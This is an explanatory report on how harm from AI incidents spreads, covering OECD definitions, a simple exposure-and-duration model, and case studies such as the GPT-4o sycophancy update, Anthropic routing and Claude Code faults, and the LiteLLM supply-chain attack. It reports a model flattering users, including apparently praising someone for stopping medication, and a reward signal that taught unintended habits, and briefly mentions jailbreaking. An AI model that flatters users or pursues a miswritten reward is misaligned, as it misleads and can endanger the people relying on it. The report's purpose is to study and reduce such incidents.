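# How harm from an AI incident spreads beyond the application where it began

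## What escalation means and what makes an incident grow

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. Some incidents harm only one person, such as when someone falls ill after following a chatbot's bad medical advice. An incident escalates when it harms more people, harms new groups of people or causes more severe harm. For example, the same bad advice may reach every user of the chatbot within hours, appear in products that other companies have built on the same technology, or hurt people who have never used the chatbot or those products.

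A model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. An application is the product people use, built around one or more models. The developer makes the model, the deployer puts it into service, and the user receives the output. Mia Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates these roles in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025). OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT. But if OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company on its model GPT-5, the insurer is the deployer and its customers are the users. A fault in GPT-5 could then reach people who don't know OpenAI is involved.

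An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act over many steps with little human direction. It may send emails, edit files or spend money, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone reads its output. Bystanders are people affected by a system they aren't using, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car.

### Incidents, hazards and disasters

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, sorts AI events by whether harm has happened and how bad it is (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). In an AI incident, one or more AI systems lead, directly or indirectly, to harm to someone's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. This includes psychological harm and harm from deliberate misuse. A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm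 to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or comparably serious violations of rights or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

The OECD uses "hazard" for situations that could plausibly lead to harm but have not. The term includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

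This ladder ranks incidents by severity rather than spread. One death makes an incident serious, but a chatbot that gives a million people slightly wrong tax advice might never count as serious. Even a disaster can be "immediate and localised". Perset and Aranda do allow for growth, defining an incident as an event "or series of events" partly because small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. They also list dimensions along which harm varies, three of which fit the three senses of escalation fairly well: geographic scale (from a single entity to the whole world), the type of entity harmed (an individual, a group, an institution, a society) and severity.

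An incident can grow in one of these ways without growing in the others. If a fault in a translation app spreads from one country to forty, it affects more people, but the harm is still mild and the users are still the same kind. If a hospital starts using the app to explain drug doses, the harm may get much worse with hardly any more users.

### Exposure, rate and duration

How much harm a fault does over its life depends on how many chances it gets, how often a chance turns into harm, and how long this goes on. For a fault that lasts several days:

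expected harmful events = the sum, over all the days, of (exposure that day × rate that day)

Exposure is the number of uses or people, including bystanders, that the fault can reach in a given time. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the opportunity for harm to occur. The unit depends on the system: conversations for a chatbot, miles for a self-driving car, decisions for a benefits algorithm. The rate is the chance that one exposure causes harm. "Expected" means the statistical average over many faults of the same kind.

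The closest published formula is one that Google engineers use to rank the risks of software outages. In *Know thy enemy*, Brown multiplies the time to detect and repair a failure by the number of such failures a year and by the share of users affected, which gives the yearly loss in minutes of downtime. The calculation above instead follows a single fault from start to finish. It also includes the rate of harm as a separate term, because an outage fails nearly everyone it reaches, while a faulty AI model may harm one user in ten thousand and serve the others well.

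Duration can also be divided into detection and repair. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022) explains that in Google's scheme, detection ends when a person learns of the problem, so any delay in telling them counts. If the logging system runs five minutes late, every detection takes five minutes longer. Repair then lasts until users are happy again. Engineers can often get to that point by going back to the previous version, even if they haven't found the cause.

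For AI it makes sense to divide repair time again, into the time it takes to decide that there is a fault and the time it takes to stop it. A crashed server is plainly broken, but people may disagree about whether a model that has become a little too agreeable, or a little worse at reading scans, has a fault at all. Hoffmann describes a case from Arkansas, where an algorithm set the hours of home care for people with disabilities and got them wrong for more than 19% of recipients. Recipients complained, but nobody with the power to act treated the complaints as a sign of a fault, and neither the state agency nor the software vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code.

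In an invented example, a chatbot holds a million conversations a day, and a new fault causes harm in one of every 10,000, or 100 a day. The company takes six days to detect the fault, two to decide what to do and two to stop it, by which time it has caused 1,000 harmful events. A second fault has the same rate of harm and also lasts ten days, but it copies itself from system to system. It reaches 10,000 conversations on the first day, and that number doubles each day. It causes one harmful event on day one, 512 on day ten and 1,023 altogether, so after ten days the two incidents look about the same size.

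| What changes | Harmful events, steady exposure | Harmful events, exposure doubling daily |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,023 |
| Half the exposure every day | 500 | 512 |
| Half the rate | 500 | 512 |
| Half the time to detect (3 days instead of 6) | 700 | 127 |
| Half the time to decide (1 day instead of 2) | 900 | 511 |
| Half the time to stop (1 day instead of 2) | 900 | 511 |
| Half of all three times | 500 | 31 |

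When exposure is steady, halving any one factor halves the harm, so a company can choose whichever is cheapest to halve. Within the duration, the longest stage has the most time to cut. If exposure instead doubles every day, half of all the harm falls on the last day, so deciding one day sooner prevents as much harm as making the model twice as safe. Halving a ten-day response would prevent 97% of the harm.

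Such a sum counts events but ignores their severity, so a misleading compliment adds as much as a death. It shows escalation to more severe harm only if someone weights the events by severity. An average rate can also hide a small group at much higher risk. The inputs are mostly guesses, too. Brown warns Google's customers not to mistake concrete numbers for precise ones and advises them to aim for estimates within an order of magnitude, which is enough to distinguish a fault that will harm ten people from one that will harm ten thousand.

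### Five routes

Incidents grow by at least five routes, and each works on a different part of the sum.

When a company sends a faulty change to all its users, it exposes them all at once. The standard example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively.

A shared component also raises exposure, across applications whose deployers may not know of each other. If forty companies build on one model, a fault in it can appear in forty products on the same day, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Sharing a component probably also delays detection, because each company sees only the complaints about its own product.

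An overloaded fallback mainly raises the rate. The fallback is the person or system that takes over when the main system cannot proceed. When too many cases arrive together, each gets slower or worse attention, and some of those cases belong to people who never used the AI. Hoffmann reports something close to this from Chicago, where the police adopted ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system. A 2024 evaluation found that it led to roughly 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number. This could happen even if every alert was correct, because the alerts and the callers drew on the same officers.

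Exposure grows over time when a problem is copied from system to system, as in the right-hand column of the table. This can happen when one AI agent passes a bad instruction to the next, or when false text ends up in material that other systems read. The copying looks harmless in its early days, when stopping it takes little effort.

The last way an incident can grow is for small harms to accumulate. The rate may be tiny and the severity low, but exposure is enormous and the duration has no natural end. Because nothing dramatic happens on any particular day, the harm may go undetected for years or forever.

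An incident can spread by several routes at once. For instance, a bad update to a shared model could flood the human support desks of every company that uses the model.

### How harm starts

Hoffmann's report addresses the related question of how AI causes harm. Hoffmann studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports run by a nonprofit, identified six mechanisms of harm, and then checked them against a random sample of 200 cases.

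Three kinds of AI harm involve intent. Harm by design comes from systems built to do damage, such as apps that turn photographs of women into fake nudes. Misuse is the harmful use of an ordinary product, as when members of the forum 4chan used a commercial voice generator to make celebrities appear to say hateful things. Attacks on AI systems include "jailbreaking", where a user words a request in a way that gets around the model's rules.

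The other mechanisms do not require malicious intent. AI failures are errors, malfunctions and bias, like the Arkansas miscalculation. Failures of human oversight occur when the person checking the machine does not catch its mistakes. In one British case, voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test for immigrants as suspected cheating. Although that figure was implausibly high, human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. Integration harm arises when a system works as intended in a setting it does not suit. Starbucks used software to match staff shifts to expected customer numbers, and its workers got schedules that changed constantly at short notice.

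AI failures played a part in 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, more than any other mechanism. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved.

These mechanisms describe how harm starts but predict little about how far it spreads. Police have wrongly arrested people after faulty face-recognition matches, one person at a time. By contrast, COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, scored more than 18,000 people in the data that the news organisation PropPublica examined, and it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The routes by which harm spreads don't depend on its cause, so a sabotaged update reaches the same users at the same speed as a botched one. Remedies divide along roughly the same line. Better testing and better human checks lower the rate,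 while slower releases and faster shutdowns cut exposure and duration even when nobody yet understands what went wrong.

### What incident counts can and cannot show

Reported incidents are rising. In September 2026, the highest entry number on the AI Incident Database's front page was 1697, though this is a running number and may not equal the total. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), by the database's editor, lists 148 new entries for May to July 2026, compared with 108 in the roundup for November 2025 to January 2026. Globaia, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports 362 incidents in 2025 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports automatically and includes hazards, showed about 19,565 results in early December 2026. The monitor and the AI Incident Database cover the same kind of event but differ more than tenfold in size, which is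 a reason to be careful with either count.

Neither total measures spread, because each entry adds one to the count no matter how many people it affected. In Atherton's list, entry 1477 concerns a Florida couple whom scammers approached with an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy. Entry 1585 covers more than 8,000 users whom the chat platform Discord reportedly banned by mistake. In entry 1546, Google's earthquake alert system reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people before the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey. Atherton also warns that clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, the summer batch contains many entries from Kosovo because Atherton searched Kosovo's local news.

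Mengesha and colleagues make the general point that a raw count of incidents mixes up how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often a use does harm. They tried to separate these factors to estimate how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users raise the subject. The database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two entries that summarised many cases.

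Mengesha and colleagues' own estimate, which extends OpenAI's published figures to all chatbots, is far higher than the count of twelve entries, rising from 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Conversations on the subject tripled over the same period, from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from about 60% to about 33%. Mengesha and colleagues call a case "escalating" only when the rate rises and exposure does not fall, and they class this one as "mitigating", with medium confidence. It is also correct to say that the incident escalated, in the plain sense that harm reached more people. The count of twelve entries is not enough to support either description.

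Self-driving cars are a rare case where press reports can be checked against better records, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision and their total mileage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those filings with the database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect match), and allowing for late reporting did not strengthen the correlation much.

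Slow harms are the least likely to be reported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that dependency on a chatbot or subtle persuasion rarely produces an event anyone could report. So far, reporting laws have done little to close this gap because they cover only the most serious cases.

Researchers have begun to record the size of each incident. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes incident data from MIT that includes the number of people involved and severity ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct and indirect effects. MIT uses a language model to rate incidents from press reports. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that nobody had fully validated this method as of January 2026. When an article doesn't give the number of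 victims, the model has little basis for estimating it.

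## One faulty change reaching every user of a product

ChatGPT, Claude and most other popular chatbots are hosted, meaning that the model runs on the company's servers and users reach it over the internet without installing anything. Once the company has put a new version on all its servers, that version answers every message, and most users don't know that anything has changed. Some people put off updating an ordinary phone app for weeks, so they still have a working copy if the new version is broken. Users of a hosted model can't stay on the old version in this way. On 6 August 2026, for instance, free and paying users of ChatGPT all began to get newer models in place of GPT-5.5 Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

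### What a company changes when it updates a model

The deepest kind of update is more training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Staff take a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and train it on examples of ideal answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt several times, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals may stand for correctness, safety, and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

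Other updates change the system prompt, the serving software or the router without changing the model itself. The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the company puts before every conversation, and staff can rewrite it without retraining the model. The serving software runs the model. Claude, Anthropic's model family, calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then picks one of the likely tokens at random. A bug in this software can therefore put nonsense into the answers even when the model is sound. The router sends each request to one of many servers.

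The product around the model also has settings, such as how much of its own earlier reasoning the model can still see, and these can affect performance a lot. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that it tripled the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on a puzzle benchmark by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories. A bad setting could presumably do damage on a similar scale.

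Which users a fault affects depends on where it occurs. A fault from training appears wherever the company uses that version of the model, while a fault in one product's system prompt stays in that product. A routing fault affects only a share of requests, which makes it harder to recognise.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality could not suit them all. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind that personality. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes a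 screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell someone it was "proud" of them for deciding to come off their medication.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement in separate tests. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. The company calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

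Before the release, OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. It generally did well on automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it.

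OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model in what it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the update felt slightly off, but the company chose to rely on the good numbers over their impression.

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times, cites three employees who say that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. If they are right, the company had identified the fault before launch but had not measured it.

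The A/B test could hardly have caught this fault. It measured whether people liked the new version and came back to it, and they did because it flattered them. Training had already rewarded the model for pleasing users, so the test checked for the same quality that had caused the problem. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have produced the same good result with more confidence.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had noticed the complaints, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025), which suggests that detection took about a day. Staff watched early usage and feedback for roughly two more days before deciding what to do. Late on Sunday 27 April they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began rolling back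 to the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable, so stopping the fault took up to two days and the whole episode about five.

Under the Google scheme that Sachto describes, detection ends as soon as a person learns of the problem, which makes Friday the better date. OpenAI gives a later date, saying the problem was clear "by Sunday", which would count most of the weekend as time spent detecting the problem rather than deciding what to do. Detection arguably ended even before the launch, when the testers objected and almost nobody had used the update.

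OpenAI's emergency prompt change reduced how often conversations went wrong while everyone still had the faulty model, and the rollback then removed the model. Because exposure was steady from Friday, a day saved at any stage would have prevented about the same amount of harm, and changing the prompt was the easy way to save one. If OpenAI had changed it on Friday evening, users would have had two fewer days of the worst flattery, and the company could have kept investigating.

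It is doubtful that the fault began on 24 April, as assumed so far. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* reports complaints about fawning answers after an earlier update on 27 March, and Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the New York Times investigation that some of the first signs came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If the March update contributed to the problem, the fault lasted at least a month, and going back one version may have restored a milder form of it.

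### A small fault that a later change made large

OpenAI released its update to all its users at once. A fault at Anthropic in August 2025 started small, then grew about twentyfold because of a change that was not itself faulty.

Anthropic explained what failed and why in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September. On 5 August the router began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming feature that let the model read up to a million tokens at once. Ordinary short requests got worse answers on those servers. The fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the method of spreading work across servers, that unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

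If traffic had been constant, 29 hours at that peak would have produced as many misrouted requests as the previous 24 days. Testing the load-balancing change on its own would have found nothing wrong, because it caused harm only in combination with an existing fault. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with the change, which was routine maintenance.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This is much higher than 0.8% or even 16% because each person sends many requests and needs only one piece of bad luck to join the count. If every request has the same independent chance *p* of going wrong, the share of users who get at least one bad reply after *n* requests is

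1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, about 30% of users will have encountered it after making 45 requests each. If it affects 16%, two requests each are nearly enough. Heavy users therefore encounter a rare fault sooner than others, and people who use a coding agent are heavy users almost by definition, since one task can involve dozens of requests.

The requests were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once the wrong server had answered a user's request, the same server was likely to answer the follow-ups. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people send 50 requests each and 0.8% of the 50,000 requests go wrong. That makes 400 bad replies with or without sticky routing, but fewer people receive them when routing is sticky.

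| How the router picks a server | People who get at least one bad reply | Bad replies for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| Afresh for every request | 331 | about 1 |
| Once for each conversation of 10 requests | 39 | about 10 |
| Once for all 50 requests | 8 | 50 |

Someone who gets one odd reply will probably just ask again, but a programmer who gets fifty in a row could lose a day's work, while a colleague trying the same thing may see nothing wrong. Anthropic says roughly this happened, and that users' reports contradicted each other because many had trouble while others had none. A company that tracks only its share of bad requests would see no difference between the rows of the table.

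Exposure also depended on where people bought access to the same model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. At its worst, the fault was almost ninety times as common on Anthropic's own service as on Amazon's.

Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other was in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens, and a workaround for a separate bug had been hiding it. Engineers had added the workaround in December 2024, after noticing that the serving software sometimes dropped the most probable next token. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. As with the load balancing, a reasonable change made an old fault worse, and the hidden bug began to spoil answers.

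Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Engineers fixed the routing on 4 September and finished releasing the fix on Anthropic's own platforms and Google's by 16 September. The fix for Amazon's platform was still under way when the postmortem came out. Most of the delay in the first month seems to have come from slow decisions rather than slow detection, since staff had the complaints but couldn't distinguish them from the usual ones. Privacy rules also slowed staff by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't sent in as feedback.

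### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026, when users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | Released | Undone | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
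| Bug that erased earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic deliberately reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because it sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, a medium setting was much faster and only slightly less capable. A notice in the product explained the change. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, so Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium.

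The bug came from an attempt to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the software was supposed to discard old reasoning once, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude Code kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated discarding also made each request more expensive to process, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits faster than they expected.

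The word limits were 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic tested them for several weeks, saw no loss of quality, and released them with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and they took the limits out.

Between 26 March and 7 April, users could be affected by the reduced reasoning, the bug or both, depending on their settings and whether they had taken a long break. This made it hard to find a cause by undoing one change and watching for improvement. When Anthropic restored the higher reasoning setting on 7 April, anyone who had left a session idle still had a forgetful assistant, so an engineer reading their complaints might reasonably have concluded that the reasoning setting had not contributed to the problem.

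InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the three changes as overlapping, but the dates show that the word limits never coincided with the other two. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three was active. It must still have looked like one long decline to users, since a week is little time for a reputation to recover and the new problem arrived with a new model they could blame. A measure of quality during that gap would have been a good check on Anthropic's explanation, but its account gives none.

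An independent audit gives Anthropic's account some support. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from reading code before changing it to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that these symptoms fit the three causes well, though the postmortem doesn't confirm everything in the audit. Some users suspected that Anthropic had discarded old reasoning to save money rather than time. Others had felt "gaslit" by the company's first response, which implied that nothing was wrong.

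One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they are working with the agent, but in an automated process the drop can stay hidden until several tasks later. The complaints that led Anthropic to these faults therefore probably came mostly from people who were watching the agent work.

### Later faults at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several that ChatGPT users could choose. The signal scored answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. In training, though, the habit grew at nearly the same relative pace without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI thinks later training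 reinforced the habit by reusing text the models had written.

The goblin habit is not known to have hurt anyone. But like the fault in the GPT-4o update, it came from a reward signal that favoured something its designers had not intended, and it spread from one small feature, an optional personality, to the whole product. Rolling back a model does not fix a successor that is already in training. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so it had the habit too. Staff had to add an instruction against it in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

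On 25 July 2026, an incompatible routing configuration stopped an internal service from fetching user data, and ChatGPT, Codex and the interface for outside developers began to fail for some users. OpenAI (2026) reports that engineers restored the old configuration in about 51 minutes. They had also tried to block the faulty one, but a bug kept the block from working. An hour and a half later, an automated system installed the faulty configuration again, and the service failed for another 34 minutes. OpenAI's planned improvements include catching such problems before a change reaches all users.

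Failures this obvious end quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 began returning errors in four Anthropic products on 27 November 2026, and the company deployed a fix six minutes after its first public notice, according to *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). The faults that made answers worse without stopping them lasted between four days and six weeks.

Companies also explain quality faults publicly less regularly than they explain outages. In May 2026, users said that GPT-5.5 had become worse in Codex. According to *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, published on the minor site AI Scroll, OpenAI found and fixed two problems within about a day of acknowledging the reports but published no postmortem. That account relies mostly on posts by the head of Codex. Other companies can't check for the two problems without knowing what they were.

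### Were the tests too narrow?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their evaluations, the standard tests they run on a model, did not cover enough. Users noticed each of these quality faults before the company acted, which seems to confirm that the tests were too narrow.

Published cases are weaker evidence about testing than they look. When a test catches a fault before release, there are no complaints and no postmortem, so the published cases are bound to be ones that the tests missed. Users also send far more requests than a test does. If a service misroutes 0.8% of its requests, a 500-question test will have about four misrouted requests, and these may not reveal the fault because, according to Anthropic, Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A million real requests would include 8,000 misrouted ones.

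Users also complain when there is much less wrong. In autumn 2025, a growing number of people said that Codex had got worse. OpenAI assigned a team of engineers to investigate full-time for a week. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found no single large fault but several small ones, including a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older machines performed slightly worse than the rest. People were also using Codex in more complicated ways, and its answers became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation several times. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought one of Anthropic's 2025 faults was worth noting because such complaints so often turn out to be unfounded. If a company rolled back every update that drew complaints,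 it would hardly ever release one.

Narrow tests explain why Anthropic missed the damage from the word limits in Claude Code, because a broader set of tests showed it. They explain the other Anthropic faults less well, because the tests for those faults ran under the wrong conditions. The routing fault existed only in the live system, so asking a correctly routed model more questions would not have revealed it. The bug that erased reasoning appeared only after an hour's break, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside Anthropic, one of them by hiding it in most sessions. Anthropic seems to partly agree, since it promised to run quality checks continuously on its live systems and to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code.

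The explanation fits GPT-4o worst of all. OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy and should have had one, but its testers had noticed something wrong. The company trusted automated tests and A/B results over its testers, which Willison (2025) considers its biggest mistake. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, asks what a sycophancy test would have shown. A poor score might have helped, mainly because managers find it harder to dismiss a number than a feeling, but they would still have had to weigh it against evidence that users liked the product and came back to it more often. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

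Better tests would have prevented some of this harm, but in each case the company was also slow to act on complaints or warnings. OpenAI took two or three days after the first public complaints to change the prompt. Anthropic took about a month in 2025 to fix its router, and about as long in 2026 to restore the reasoning setting. In 2025 Anthropic said it had no clear way to connect the complaints it saw online with its recent changes. OpenAI's Codex team built a way to do this by expanding the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation through the whole system to the machine that had produced the answer. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

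## Separate applications failing together because they share a model or supplier

When a fault in a model affects ChatGPT, switching to another company's product may not help if that product uses the same model. Having several applications to choose from protects people only if the applications fail at different times.

### More bad days with the same average

Suppose that ten applications each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 1 in 100 billion billion. Now suppose that the applications share a component, such as a model, and that a tenth of each application's failures come from it. All ten applications fail whenever the component does, which happens on 0.1% of days, or about once every three years.

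Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the expected results are as follows (rounded to whole days).

| Applications failing that day | Days, if failures are independent | Days, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,044 | 9,126 |
| One | 914 | 830 |
| Two to nine | 43 | 35 |
| All ten | 0 | 10 |
| Total failures, counting each application | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each application fails 100 times in both columns, so no company would see a difference in its own records. Days without any failure become slightly more common, and only the worst days get worse.

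Days when applications fail together matter most to people who keep a second application as a backup. If two applications fail independently, both fail on 1 day in 10,000. With the shared component, both fail on about 1 day in 925, and adding eight more backups only reduces the days when all of them fail to 1 in 1,000.

### How far the LiteLLM compromise reached

LiteLLM is free software that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Developers usually get it from PyPI, the public index of Python software, where it gets 15 to 20 million installs a week. Many other programs, from basic scripts to coding agents, depend on it, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. Some people therefore install LiteLLM without choosing it.

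On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM containing malware that stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that on 19 March the same group had compromised another shared component, Trivy, which scans software for security problems. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy when building new versions, so the compromise exposed the key needed to publish LiteLLM on PyPI. By 27 March the campaign had also reached Telnyx, a package for telephone services, according to Datadog Security Labs.

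The first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared at 10:39 UTC. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* says that researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48 because a bug in the malware crashed their system. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. By then people and automated systems had downloaded it more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs at the time fetched the latest version automatically, while the rest were set to use a particular older one.

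In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief say that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), much less than PyPI's figure of two and a half hours. PyPI's figure is more believable, because at the usual rate of about 1,700 LiteLLM installs a minute from PyPI, 40 minutes would allow only 68,000 downloads even if every install had fetched a bad version.

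The number of organisations the attack harmed is harder to establish. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a figure of more than 2,500, along with 434,000 software pipelines, the automated systems that build and test programs. Both figures come from an AI-generated summary of news reports. The pipelines also outnumber the downloads by more than three to one, so some pipelines must have used copies or only been at risk.

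According to LiteLLM's notice, quoted in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, users who ran the official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the software, were not affected. The image specified fixed versions of everything it contained, so it never fetched the malicious versions.

Blocking the package stopped new installs, but a stolen key works until its owner replaces it. PyPI warns that attackers use such keys to put malware into other packages, whose users then have their keys stolen too. The March attack spread from Trivy to LiteLLM in this way.

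LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that a clean version was released on 30 March from a rebuilt system with stronger checks. On 21 October attackers got into the release system again, and it built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0. The signature correctly showed that the package came from LiteLLM, even though the package was malicious. LiteLLM (2026) also describes ordinary mistakes that reached many customers. For six days in July, two versions stopped Claude Code from reusing text it had already processed when customers ran it through one of Amazon's interfaces. The answers stayed correct, but teams' daily spending doubled or tripled among the customers who reported the problem.

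PyPI advises developers to wait, for example three days, before installing new versions. Waiting would have protected them in March, but it also delays urgent security fixes and depends on someone else finding the malware first. The March malware was found by a user whose computer crashed, and it might have been found later if every user had waited three days.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

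On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok all began failing within an hour and a half of each other. Claude's errors started at about 13:23 UTC, Grok's at 13:30 and ChatGPT's at 14:43, according to company status pages and incident records reported in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Grok's outage was the longest, at 3 hours 37 minutes, and all three services were working again by 17:07. Some users of Google's Gemini also complained, but Google had not confirmed a widespread outage.

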